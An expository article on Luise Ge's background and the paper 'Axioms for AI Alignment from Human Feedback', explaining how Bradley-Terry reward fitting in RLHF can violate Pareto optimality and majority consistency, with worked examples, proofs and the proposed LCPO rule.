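# Luise Ge and the use of social-choice axioms to judge how AI systems learn from human feedback

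## Who is Luise Ge, and what question does the paper ask?

Luise Ge is a doctoral student in computer science at Washington University in St. Louis. She works on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, and on what a computer can learn from people's choices. Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, to people's choices between responses. They then train a language model to produce responses that score well. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) treat fitting the reward model as a vote among the people who gave the feedback. They ask whether it meets the standards that theorists apply to voting rules, and prove that the usual fitting method does not meet them.

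Ge writes on her site, last updated in November 2024, that she started at the University of Edinburgh as a cognitive science student who wanted to know how the mind works, and was then struck by the beauty of maths. In a 2025 CV she lists a first-class degree in artificial intelligence and mathematics from Edinburgh (2018 to 2022), a master's in pure mathematics from Imperial College London (2022 to 2023) and a doctorate at Washington University that she began in 2023 and expects to finish in 2028. She names Yevgeniy Vorobeychik as her adviser in the CV, and both Vorobeychik and Brendan Juba on the site. She was still at Washington University in March 2026, the affiliation she gives in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), by Ge, Halpern and colleagues.

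Ge was interested in collective decisions before her doctorate. For her Edinburgh thesis, she implemented an algorithm for dividing chores fairly. In an earlier CV, she reports that even her improved version became very hard to compute once there were five people and five chores. In an undated WashU profile, *Luise Ge*, she says she had most enjoyed fair allocation and algorithmic game theory because they need a lot of maths and still have "a tighter connection to the world". She has said little publicly about AI. She says she returned to computer science because of philosophical considerations and social impact, and adds that she prefers to avoid the term "AI" because people interpret it in too many ways. She does not elaborate, and one sentence is too little evidence to infer a position from.

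The axioms paper has seven authors. Ge, Vorobeychik and Junlin Wu were at Washington University, and Daniel Halpern, Evi Micha, Ariel Procaccia and Itai Shapira were at Harvard. The surnames are listed alphabetically, which Ge notes on her site with "(α-β)", so her name would come first whatever share of the work she did. She is the first-listed author, but calling her the lead author would be a guess, and the results belong to all seven. They worked on the project from September 2023 to May 2024. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper as a spotlight, which Ge's CV says went to 2.1% of submissions.

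### What comparisons reveal about one person

In the same months, Ge was working with her two advisers on a narrower problem. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) ask how much a computer can learn about one person's preferences by having that person choose between two options at a time. They assume that the person scores each option by a weighted sum of its features, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Someone looking for a flat might give low rent a weight of 0.7 and floor space a weight of 0.3. The computer sees the features and the answers but not the weights.

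Predicting the person's future answers is a different task from recovering the weights. Suppose an outside source supplies the pairs of options and the person always answers correctly. Prediction is then easy, since the number of comparisons required grows roughly in proportion to the number of features and in inverse proportion to the tolerated error rate, but recovering the weights can be impossible. The three authors prove this by imagining a source that only offers pairs in which one option is better on every feature. If one flat is always both cheaper and larger, everybody picks it, and even a million answers would not show how this person would trade rent against space.

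Real answers contain mistakes, and in the usual models people make most of them when two options are nearly tied. In the worst case, where every pair is nearly tied, each answer is almost a coin flip, and even prediction requires a number of comparisons that grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. The authors make prediction efficient again by assuming that the pairs are reasonably well spread out. Noise can also help. If the chance of a mistake depends in a known way on the gap between two scores, the size of the gap can be estimated from how often a person picks one option over the other. Perfectly consistent answers would show only which option scores higher.

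Learning the weights is much easier when the computer can choose the questions. Each time, it picks a pair of options that cuts the remaining possible weights roughly in half. With *m* features and a target error of ε, on the order of *m* log(√*m*/ε) error-free answers suffice. If the answers are noisy, the computer repeats each question and takes the majority answer. But someone must produce pairs of options that differ in exactly the desired way, which is easy when the options are lists of numbers and much harder when they are paragraphs of text.

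All of this assumes one person, or many people who want the same thing. In their 2026 paper, Ge and colleagues describe such work as dealing with a single preference and treating observed disagreement as noise.

### From choices to a reward

RLHF as developers usually practise it rests on the same presumption. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey by six researchers, four of whom were among the seven who wrote the axioms paper, describes the standard procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers gather many such choices from many annotators and fit one reward model to all of them. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

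The fitting step normally uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, a statistical model of how people choose. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the rewards of *a* and *b*, the chance that a person prefers *a* is

$$\Pr[a \succ b] = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. The option with the higher reward has about a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and about 88% if it is 2. Training uses this formula to find the rewards that would make the recorded choices most probable, which is called maximum likelihood estimation. Each recorded choice of *a* over *b* adds a penalty of ln(1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))), which is 0.13 if the model's reward for *a* is 2 higher than for *b*, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. The developer picks the reward model with the smallest total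 penalty.

Now suppose 100 people compare *a* with *b*, and 70 choose *a*. With no other data to fit, the best gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The BTL fit gives this same gap in two different situations. In one, *a* really is better, everyone is trying to pick the better option, and each person gets it right 70% of the time. In the other, 70 people want *a*, 30 want *b*, and nobody has made a mistake.

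The difference matters in the final step of training. In the idealised version that Halpern and colleagues analyse, this step multiplies the odds of *a* against *b* by e^(β × gap), where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high reward. If the two responses were equally likely beforehand, then β = 1 gives odds of 7 to 3, which matches the original split, and β = 5 gives odds of about 69 to 1. That result is fine if the 30 were mistaken, but if they wanted something else, they will almost never get it.

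In the axioms paper, Ge and colleagues accept that maximum likelihood is suitable when people are making noisy estimates of a common truth. But they argue that people can often legitimately disagree about how an AI system should behave because they have different values or priorities. Fitting one reward function to these people's feedback aggregates their preferences, even if nobody intended it to. Ge and colleagues therefore use the axiomatic approach, which the economist Kenneth Arrow brought to prominence in 1951. It involves listing properties that any acceptable rule should have, then checking which rules have them.

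The argument's strength depends on the task. Halpern and colleagues grant that the standard methods have worked well where evaluators largely agree. Most real feedback datasets presumably contain both some error and some honest disagreement, and the BTL fit does not distinguish the two.

### Linear social choice

To apply axioms one needs an exact description of the vote. In the model that Ge and colleagues set up, each prompt-and-response pair is a candidate and each person who gives feedback is a voter. A candidate *c* comes with a feature vector **x**_c, a list of *d* numbers describing it. A parameter vector θ, also a list of *d* numbers, says how much each feature counts, and the reward is the inner product of the two lists:

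$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x}_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}.$$

If candidate *a* has features (3, 1) and candidate *b* has features (1, 2), a voter with parameter vector (1, 1) gives them rewards of 4 and 3 and so prefers *a*. A voter with parameter vector (1, 3) gives them rewards of 6 and 7 and prefers *b*. Nobody observes these parameter vectors. Each voter submits a ranking of all the candidates, and the collection of rankings is called the profile. An aggregation rule takes the profile and must return a ranking that also comes from a single parameter vector. The authors call this setting linear social choice.

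The linear form has some basis in practice. A reward model built on a language model first converts the text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes a score from that list. If the developer holds the embedding fixed and the last step is a weighted sum, the reward is linear in this sense. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026), a study of how much welfare voting rules can lose, points out that recommendation systems often have the same structure. The assumption of full rankings is further from practice, because real annotators supply only a few comparisons each. This doesn't weaken the negative results, because if BTL fails even with complete information about every voter, a shortage of data can't be the cause.

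Unlike in an ordinary election, most conceivable rankings may be unavailable in this model. A ranking is feasible if some parameter vector produces it without ties. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give about the smallest possible example, with candidates *a*, *b* and *c* at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and a single number θ as the parameter. If θ is positive, the ranking is *c*, *b*, *a*, and if θ is negative, it is *a*, *b*, *c*. The other four orderings cannot occur. Suppose position represents the length of a response. A reward that depends linearly on length can favour the longest response or the shortest, but it can never put the medium one first, however many people would be happy with it as a compromise. Adding the square of the length as a second feature would make that possible, though with a larger set of candidates some rankings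 would again be infeasible.

The restriction rules out a larger share of rankings as the number of candidates grows. For any pair of candidates, the parameter vectors that give both the same reward form a flat boundary through the origin, and each region between boundaries corresponds to one feasible ranking. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so with two features there are at most 45 boundary lines, which allow at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. More features allow more rankings, but developers typically have far more possible responses than features.

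Ge and colleagues also assume that every voter's own ranking is feasible, reasoning that the features are rich enough to capture what people care about. This may be their most questionable assumption. Nasipuri and colleagues object that real people may disagree in ways the features can't express.

### Two axioms

Pareto optimality (PO) requires the output to rank *a* above *b* whenever every voter does. If all 100 annotators prefer the answer with the correct drug dose to the one with the wrong dose, the correct answer must get the higher reward.

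PO is about as weak a demand as one can think of, and every standard voting method meets it in the classical setting, where any ranking can be the output. It can always be met in linear social choice too, by copying a single voter's ranking, which is feasible by assumption and respects everything the voters agree on. Nobody proposes such a dictatorship, but it shows that the geometry alone does not force a rule to violate PO.

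Under pairwise majority consistency (PMC), if a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates, the output must be that ranking. On the line above, if two voters rank *c*, *b*, *a* and one ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, the output must be *c*, *b*, *a*.

PMC is the more demanding of the two, and only some standard voting methods satisfy it. It also requires nothing for many profiles, because it applies only when a feasible ranking agrees with every majority. If one voter ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, another *b*, *c*, *a*, and a third *c*, *a*, *b*, then majorities prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, and no ranking can agree with all three. Even when the majorities form a ranking, it may be infeasible although every voter's own ranking is feasible, and Ge and colleagues construct a profile where this happens.

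Both axioms constrain only the order of the rewards, not their sizes. That is enough for judging a ranking, but the language model trains on the sizes, so the finished system can depend on much more than a correct order, as the odds of 69 to 1 suggest. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not lead to a language model that shares them.

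## Why can standard reward training overrule a unanimous preference?

BTL fitting minimises a total penalty, and a pair on which everyone agrees adds its penalty to the sum like any other pair. As a result, the fit with the smallest total sometimes ranks that pair the wrong way round. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with BTL and with a wide family of similar methods.

### The theorem

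The family consists of loss-based rules. A loss function ℓ turns each disagreement between the reward model and a voter into a penalty. If a voter ranks *a* above *b*, the penalty is ℓ(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)), so the number inside the brackets is positive when the rewards contradict the voter. Write *n*(*a* ≻ *b*) for the number of voters who rank *a* above *b*. The rule then chooses the θ that minimises

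$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{a\neq b} n(a\succ b)\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big).$$

Setting ℓ(*x*) = ln(1 + e^*x*) gives exactly the BTL penalty, so BTL is one member of the family.

Theorem 3.1 of the axioms paper shows that any loss-based rule fails both PO, which protects unanimous preferences, and PMC, which protects a feasible majority ranking, if its loss ℓ meets two conditions. The loss must fall below ℓ(0) somewhere, and it must be either nondecreasing and convex (its slope never falls as *x* grows) or strictly convex (its slope always rises).

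The BTL loss qualifies because it is increasing and strictly convex, and it falls from ln 2 (about 0.69) at zero towards 0 as the rewards agree more strongly with the voter. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 + *x*), also qualifies. The condition on ℓ(0) excludes functions such as max(0, *x*). With these, a parameter vector of zeros already minimises the total loss, but it gives every candidate the same reward and so doesn't rank them.

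An axiom must hold for every possible profile, so a rule fails it by violating it on just one. Halpern and colleagues explicitly restate the PO half of the result as the existence of a set of candidates, features and a population for which the learned reward reverses a unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't imply that BTL does this on every dataset, or on most of them, and it gives no estimate of how often it happens.

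### An example with six candidates and four voters

A numerical example of the proof's construction has three candidates, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a near-copy of each, *a′*, *b′* and *c′*. Three voters have the parameter vector (1, 4) and one has (−1, 0). The table shows the rewards each kind of voter assigns and the rewards BTL assigns after fitting the four voters' rankings.

| Candidate | Features | Voters with (1, 4) | Voter with (−1, 0) | BTL fit |
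|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 6.0 | −2.0 | 1.51 |
| *a′* | (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 1.44 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| *b′* | (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.72 |
| *c′* | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three voters rank the candidates *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c*. The fourth ranks them *c′*, *c*, *b′*, *b*, *a′*, *a*. They split three to one on fourteen of the fifteen pairs, but all four prefer *c′* to *c*.

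BTL is fitted only to the rankings, and its best parameter vector is about (0.714, 0.081). This gives *c′* a reward of −0.0714 + 0.0041, or about −0.067. Since *c* is at the origin, its reward is 0 whatever the parameters are. The fitted model therefore ranks *c* above *c′* and predicts that a person would choose *c* about 52% of the time, although nobody did. This violates PO. It also violates PMC, because the three voters' ranking is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair, but the model's ranking differs from it in the last two places.

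Linearity ties the reward of *c′* to the rewards of *a* and *b*. The feature vector of *c′* equals 0.2 times that of *b* minus 0.15 times that of *a*, so for any parameter vector

$$r(c') = 0.2\,r(b) - 0.15\,r(a).$$

So *c′* beats *c* only if *r*(*b*) is more than three quarters of *r*(*a*). The three voters satisfy this because they put *b* close to *a*, at 5 against 6. The fourth satisfies it with negative numbers, since −1 is greater than −1.5. But rankings don't show how close *b* is to *a*. The voters split three to one on both *a* against *b* and *b* against *c*, so BTL places *b* roughly halfway between *a* and *c*, which is too low for *c′* to beat *c*.

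The best parameter vector that at least ties *c′* with *c* is about (0.354, 0.708), but it raises the total penalty from about 35.9 to 36.3. The penalty on the unanimous pair falls by 0.14, while the penalties on the fourteen disputed pairs rise by 0.50 in total. BTL minimizes the total penalty, so it overrules the four voters.

More data of the same kind would not help. If each voter were replaced by a thousand identical voters, every term in the sum would grow by the same factor and the optimum would not change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulation that supports this. It uses the same arrangement of candidates with slightly different numbers, a 60–40 split between the two kinds of voter, and some random error in the answers. As the number of comparisons per pair grew from 5 to 2,000, BTL's violation rates rose until it broke both axioms in all thirty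 runs.

The reversed gap is small, however. If the developer pushes towards high reward with β = 5, a gap of 0.067 multiplies the odds of *c* against *c′* by only about 1.4. The general proof relies on choosing *c′* close enough to *c*, so it doesn't guarantee a large reversal either. Two responses with nearly the same features may be paraphrases, in which case the reversal does little harm. It could matter much more if they differ by one digit in a drug dose and the embedding barely registers that digit.

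### The general proof

The worked example covers one loss function. To cover the whole family, Ge and colleagues start with the three-candidate core, *a* = (2, 1), *b* = (1, 1) and *c* = (0, 0). A fraction *p* of the voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and the rest rank *c*, *b*, *a*. Define

$$g(x) = p\,\ell(-x) + (1-p)\,\ell(x),$$

which is the average penalty on a pair when the reward gap in the majority's favour is *x*. Because *r*(*c*) = 0, the rule minimises *g*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) + *g*(*r*(*a*)) + *g*(*r*(*b*)).

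With *r*(*a*) fixed, moving *r*(*b*) to the midpoint between *r*(*a*) and *r*(*c*) replaces two unequal gaps with their average. Since *g* is convex, the total cannot rise, so there is always an optimum with *r*(*b*) halfway. Some losses may have other optima too, so the proof has to cover all of them. It shows that for a suitable *p* between one half and one, every optimum puts *r*(*a*) above some positive threshold and *r*(*b*) at or below a lower one.

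The rewards determine the parameters through θ₁ = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) and θ₂ = 2*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*). The thresholds therefore give constants *A*₃ > 0 and *A*₄ such that every optimum has θ₁ > *A*₃ and θ₂ < *A*₄. For BTL, the only optimum has *r*(*b*) exactly half of *r*(*a*), so θ₂ = 0 and the second feature has no effect on the reward for any *p* between one half and one. With *p* = 3/4, as in the worked example, the core optimum is about (0.756, 0).

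The near-copies exploit this. For a small ε, the authors place *a′* and *b′* at a distance ε to the left of *a* and *b*, and put *c′* at (−ε, δε), where δ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen so that δ*A*₄ < *A*₃. (The worked example has ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5.) The majority ranks *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c* and the minority ranks *c′*, *c*, *b′*, *b*, *a′*, *a*. The reward of *c′* is then

$$r(c') = \varepsilon(-\theta_1 + \delta\theta_2).$$

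At any optimum of the core, this is less than ε(−*A*₃ + δ*A*₄), which is negative, so every such optimum ranks *c′* below *c*.

It remains to show that adding the copies does not move the optimum far enough to rescue *c′*. Suppose that ε is zero, so that each copy sits exactly on its original. Every pair in the core then appears four times, once for each choice of original or copy on either side. The three pairs made of a candidate and its own copy have a reward gap of zero whatever θ is. With the penalties expressed per voter, the six-candidate loss is

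$$\mathcal{L}^{0}(\theta) = 4\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{core}}(\theta) + 3\,\ell(0),$$

and it has the same optima as the core.

The loss changes continuously as ε rises slightly above zero. The optima also stay within a bounded region, because a very long θ would create a huge gap on some disputed pair, and the voters on the losing side would add a huge penalty. Berge's maximum theorem then guarantees that, for small enough ε, the optima stay close to those at ε = 0 and so remain in the region where *c* beats *c′*. Every voter prefers *c′*, so PO fails. PMC also fails, because the majority's ranking is feasible.

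One odd case remains, where ℓ is lower at some positive *x* than at zero, so the rule assigns a lower loss to mildly contradicting a voter than to a tie. For such a loss, the proof uses only two candidates, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one voter who prefers the first. Some parameter vector that contradicts the voter has a lower loss than every vector that agrees, so the rule ranks the second candidate first.

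### A slip in the published proof

According to the paper, the parameter vector (1, 1) produces the majority's ranking, and the seventh footnote lists a reward of (1 − δ)ε for *c′*. That reward has the wrong sign. With (1, 1), the reward of *c′* is −ε + δε, which is negative because δ is less than 1. A voter with that vector would rank *c* above *c′*, so the preference described as unanimous in the proof would not be unanimous.

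The vector (1, 2/δ) fixes this. It gives *c′* a reward of −ε + 2ε = ε, just above *c*, and keeps the other four candidates in the stated order. With δ = 0.5 it is (1, 4), the vector of the three voters in the worked example. The rest of the proof can stay the same because the loss depends on the voters' rankings, not on the vectors behind them. Nasipuri and colleagues also report in a footnote that the proof uses an incorrect but fixable value of θ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* keeps the vector (1, 1) in its simulation and sets δ = 2. That works for BTL, where θ₂ is zero at the core optimum, but for other losses the proof may need a small δ.

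### Disagreement as a limit on the parameters

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, offer an intuition for this failure that starts with how disagreement affects the length of the parameter vector θ. If all the voters in the worked example had the vector (1, 4), BTL could satisfy every comparison and drive the total penalty towards zero by lengthening θ. Any θ that got even one pair wrong would do worse, so PO would hold. When voters disagree, lengthening θ increases the penalties from voters on the losing side of a comparison, so the best θ has a limited length.

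Hollender and Kraiczy describe this limit as a budget. Pairs whose features differ a lot, and pairs whose differences point in a common direction, have the most influence on how the rule allocates it. In the worked example, the difference between *a* and *c* is twenty times as long as the difference between *c′* and *c*. Ranking *c′* correctly would require the second parameter to be at least twice the first, but every pair of an *a* and a *b* differs only in the first feature. Halpern and colleagues similarly say in their survey that a unanimous comparison can lie along a weak direction in the overall fit.

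To isolate the effect of the budget, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with a single voter and a θ whose length is fixed at 1. The candidates are *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 0) and *c* = (−δ, δ) for a tiny δ. A voter with the vector (0.5, 1), for example, ranks *a* first, *c* second and *b* third. The comparisons of *a* with the other two dominate the loss, and putting nearly all of the length into the first feature fits both of them best. This gives *c* a negative reward and places it below *b*, even though the voter prefers *c*. Without the fixed length, BTL could copy the voter's ranking. Disagreement among several voters imposes a similar limit, even when nobody sets one.

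This also shows which parts of the original construction are essential. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that four candidates are enough for a violation, because only one point needs a near-copy. If *a′* and *b′* are dropped from the worked example, BTL still gives *c′* a reward of about −0.008, just below that of *c*. Three candidates are not enough if there are two features and the candidates don't lie on one line, because a linear reward can then produce any reward gaps between them, just as an unrestricted reward can.

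### Unrestricted rewards and the Borda count

Suppose a developer could give each candidate its own reward, with no features or parameter vector linking them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that BTL would then rank candidates by their Borda counts, provided that all pairs are equally likely to be compared. A candidate's Borda count is the average share of voters who prefer it to another candidate drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

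The proof is short. Write σ(*t*) for the chance of winning that BTL assigns to a reward gap of *t*, and *P*(*y* ≻ *z*) for the share of voters who prefer *y* to *z*. At the optimum, changing the reward of any one candidate *y* cannot reduce the penalty, and setting that derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\sum_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$

The right side is the Borda count of *y*, apart from a constant factor. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for *y*, and a candidate with a higher reward always has more predicted wins. So the rewards rank the candidates in the same order as their Borda counts.

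The Borda count respects unanimity. If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, then anyone who prefers *b* to a third candidate also prefers *a* to that candidate, so *a* does at least as well as *b* against every other candidate and wins their direct contest. In the six-candidate example, the Borda counts are 0.75 for *a*, 0.65 for *a′*, 0.55 for *b*, 0.45 for *b′*, 0.40 for *c′* and 0.20 for *c*. BTL with unrestricted rewards would therefore return the majority's ranking, with *c′* above *c*.

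With linear rewards, the optimum satisfies one equation for each feature instead of one for each candidate, and each equation weights a candidate's error by the size of that feature. In the example, *c* has features (0, 0), so its error has no weight, and the error for *c′* has very little. The voters' rankings give *c′* an average of 2 wins out of 5 and *c* an average of 1, but the fitted model predicts about 1.45 for *c′* and 1.53 for *c*, and the two equations do not correct this reversal.

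Unlike PO, PMC can fail under BTL even with unrestricted rewards. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank *b*, *c*, *a*. Majorities prefer *a* to both *b* and *c*, and everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so PMC requires the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*. But the Borda count is 0.6 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*, and BTL puts *b* first. Linearity causes the PO failure, but BTL itself also contributes to the PMC failure because it counts the size of each majority as well as its direction.

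Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, had already found this pattern for BTL and similar models without features. Their version of PO applies when candidate *a* beats *b* head to head and has more wins and fewer losses than *b* against every other candidate. If a fit put *a* below *b*, swapping their rewards would make the recorded choices more probable, so the fit could not be the best one. With linear rewards, the swap may be impossible. In the six-candidate example, the rewards of *c* and *c′* can't be swapped because *c*'s reward is always zero.

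For PMC, Noothigattu and colleagues give a dataset in which *a* beats *b* by 3 to 2, *a* beats *c* by 3 to 2, and *b* beats *c* by 10 to 1. BTL gives rewards of 0 to *a*, about 0.32 to *b* and about −1.26 to *c*, ranking *b* above *a* because of *b*'s lopsided win over *c*. They also sampled uniformly at random from three-candidate datasets with a clear majority ranking, and BTL departed from that ranking in 16.6% of the samples. They didn't regard this as pathological, and argued that PMC is less universally desirable than PO. They concluded that their results on the whole supported using such models for decisions that affect society.

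That support rested largely on PO and on a guarantee that extra votes for a candidate never hurt it. The linear result removes the guarantee of PO for reward models that must score responses nobody has compared. A developer can't avoid the problem by returning to unrestricted rewards, because assigning a separate reward to each recorded response gives no score to a new one.

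## What rules did the authors propose instead?

Ge and colleagues begin with a small change to the loss function. The rule no longer adds a penalty for every voter whom the rewards contradict. It adds one penalty for each pair on which they contradict the majority:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{maj}}(\theta)=\sum_{a\neq b}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{most voters prefer } a \text{ to } b\big]\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big).$$

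The bracketed term is 1 if more than half of the voters prefer *a* to *b*, and 0 otherwise. A majority of 51% therefore counts as much as one of 99%.

With this change, the rule satisfies PMC for any nondecreasing loss that falls below ℓ(0) somewhere (Theorem 3.6). If some θ produces a ranking that agrees with every majority, multiplying θ by a large number widens every gap in the majority's favour. Since the losing side no longer adds any penalty, the total loss approaches its lowest possible value. Any other ranking contradicts at least one majority, which adds at least ℓ(0) to the loss. In the six-candidate example, the rule returns the three voters' ranking, with *c′* above *c*.

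Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already do something close to this, reducing the answers on each pair to a majority label before fitting BTL. With unrestricted rewards, fitting BTL to majority labels gives the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by Copeland score, the number of other candidates each one beats in head-to-head majority votes. The Copeland result follows from the Borda result, because once every vote share is 0 or 1, the sum of a candidate's shares is its number of majority wins.

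### Why majorities are not enough

The majority-based loss still fails PO. It gives a C1 rule, meaning one whose output depends only on which candidate wins each majority contest. According to Theorem 3.7, every C1 rule that must return a feasible ranking fails PO. Linearity is again the cause, because the ordinary Copeland rule is C1 and satisfies PO when any ranking can be the output.

The proof uses nine candidates with four features each. Candidates *u*₁ to *u*₄ sit at (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and *v*₁ to *v*₄ sit at the opposite points, starting with (−1, 0, 0, 0). The ninth candidate, *s*, sits at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the four parameters, so it is at most four fifths of the largest absolute value among them. One of the *u* or *v* candidates has a reward equal to that largest absolute value, so no linear reward can put *s* first.

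The proof uses four profiles of five voters, with the same winner in each of the 36 majority contests. In every profile, each voter ranks one *u* first, *s* second, then the other three *u*s, then all the *v*s. No more than two voters share a first choice, so *s* beats every other candidate by majority. A C1 rule must return the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking has to put some candidate above *s*. If that candidate is a *v*, the ranking violates PO because all five voters prefer *s* to every *v*. If it is a *u*, the ranking violates PO in the profile where no voter puts that *u* first. For *u*₁, this is the profile in which one voter puts *u*₂ first, two put *u*₃ first and two put *u*₄ first, so all five prefer *s* to *u*₁.

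The paper's main text describes this profile as having an infeasible majority ranking. In the published proof, however, the majorities form a cycle from *u*₁ through *u*₂, *u*₃ and *u*₄ back to *u*₁, so there is no majority ranking. The theorem still holds, and a smaller profile with three voters does have an infeasible majority ranking. Each voter puts a different *u* first and *s* second, then lists the remaining *u*s in numerical order. Each also ranks the *v*s in the reverse of their own order for the *u*s. At least two of the three voters agree with the order *s*, *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃, *u*₄ on every pair, whichever *u* nobody puts first.

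The theorem also rules out an easy way to satisfy both axioms. If a C1 rule satisfied PO, it would automatically satisfy PMC. When a feasible ranking agrees with every majority, the majority contests have the same results as they would if every voter had submitted that ranking. PO would force the rule to return that ranking if the voters were unanimous, so a C1 rule would also have to return it when they were not.

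### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

The authors' main proposal therefore uses a second kind of information, the list of unanimous pairs. Leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO) works as follows:

1. Compute every candidate's Copeland score.
2. List every pair on which all voters agree.
3. For first place, go through the candidates from the highest Copeland score down. Choose the first one that some linear reward can put at the top while respecting every unanimous pair.
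4. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

Each test in steps 3 and 4 is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. It searches for a θ with *r*(*a*) ≥ *r*(*b*) + 1 for every pair in which *a* must rank above *b*. The 1 rules out ties without excluding any feasible ranking, because multiplying θ by a large enough number makes every gap at least 1.

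With *m* candidates, there are at most *m* tests for first place, *m* − 1 for second and so on, for a total of *m*(*m* + 1)/2. Six candidates therefore require at most 21 programs, and a thousand require at most about half a million. The authors describe the programs as relatively small, and the running time is polynomial, but a feedback dataset can contain far more than a thousand responses. A 2026 alternative by Nasipuri and colleagues solves a single, larger program.

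In the six-candidate example, the Copeland scores of *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′* and *c* are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the voters agree unanimously only that *c′* ranks above *c*. The parameter vector (10, 40) gives the candidates rewards of 60, 59, 50, 49, 1 and 0, so each of LCPO's tests succeeds on the first candidate tried. LCPO returns the three-voter majority's ranking.

The vector (100, 400) would pass the same tests with gaps ten times as large. LCPO as defined doesn't determine which vector to use, so a developer would have to set the scale some other way.

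The three-voter profile above is harder. Suppose nobody puts *u*₁ first. The highest Copeland score is 8, for *s*, but no linear reward can put *s* first. *u*₁ is next with 7. Plain leximax Copeland, which doesn't check for unanimous pairs, would put *u*₁ first and violate PO. LCPO rejects *u*₁ because all three voters prefer *s* to it, and instead picks *u*₂, which has a score of 6 and passes the check. It then puts *s* second and *u*₁ third, which exactly matches the ranking of the voter who put *u*₂ first.

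### Why its guarantees hold

LCPO satisfies PO, PMC, majority consistency and winner monotonicity (Theorem 4.3). Majority consistency requires the output to rank a candidate first if more than half of the voters do. Winner monotonicity requires the candidate ranked first in the output to stay first if a voter moves that candidate up in their ranking.

LCPO satisfies PO because it can only output rankings that place one candidate above another whenever every voter does. At least one such ranking always exists, because any single voter's ranking meets this condition.

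To show that the rule satisfies PMC, suppose that a feasible ranking agrees with every majority. Its top candidate beats all *m* − 1 others, the next beats *m* − 2, and so on down to zero, so ordering candidates by Copeland score reproduces this ranking. The ranking also respects every unanimous pair, because a unanimous preference is a majority preference. Every test therefore succeeds on the first try.

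The proof of majority consistency is similar. A candidate whom most voters rank first beats every other candidate head-to-head and has the highest Copeland score, so LCPO tests it first. It passes because those voters' rankings are feasible and put it at the top.

BTL lacks this property. In the earlier example where three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank *b*, *c*, *a*, most voters put *a* first but BTL puts *b* first. Linear rewards give the same result if the three candidates have two features and don't lie on one line. In a 2025 conference summary of the paper by Ge and colleagues, Micha writes that the widely used method fails all the axioms that LCPO meets. The paper proves this only for PO and PMC and does not settle whether BTL satisfies winner monotonicity.

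LCPO also satisfies winner monotonicity, which means that it still chooses the winner *a* after a voter moves *a* up. The move can only raise the Copeland score of *a* and lower the other scores, so no new candidate gets tested before *a*. It can also only add to the list of unanimous pairs, and any new pair has *a* on top. Candidates that LCPO tested before *a* and rejected therefore fail again, because the conditions are at least as strict. Every acceptable ranking with *a* first remains acceptable, since the new conditions all favour *a*, so LCPO chooses *a* again.

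### What LCPO gives up

LCPO fails separability, which requires that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, pooling their votes produces that ranking too. A developer might therefore get the same order from each of two sets of annotators but a different order from their combined data. BTL with unrestricted rewards avoids this problem because merging the groups averages their Borda counts.

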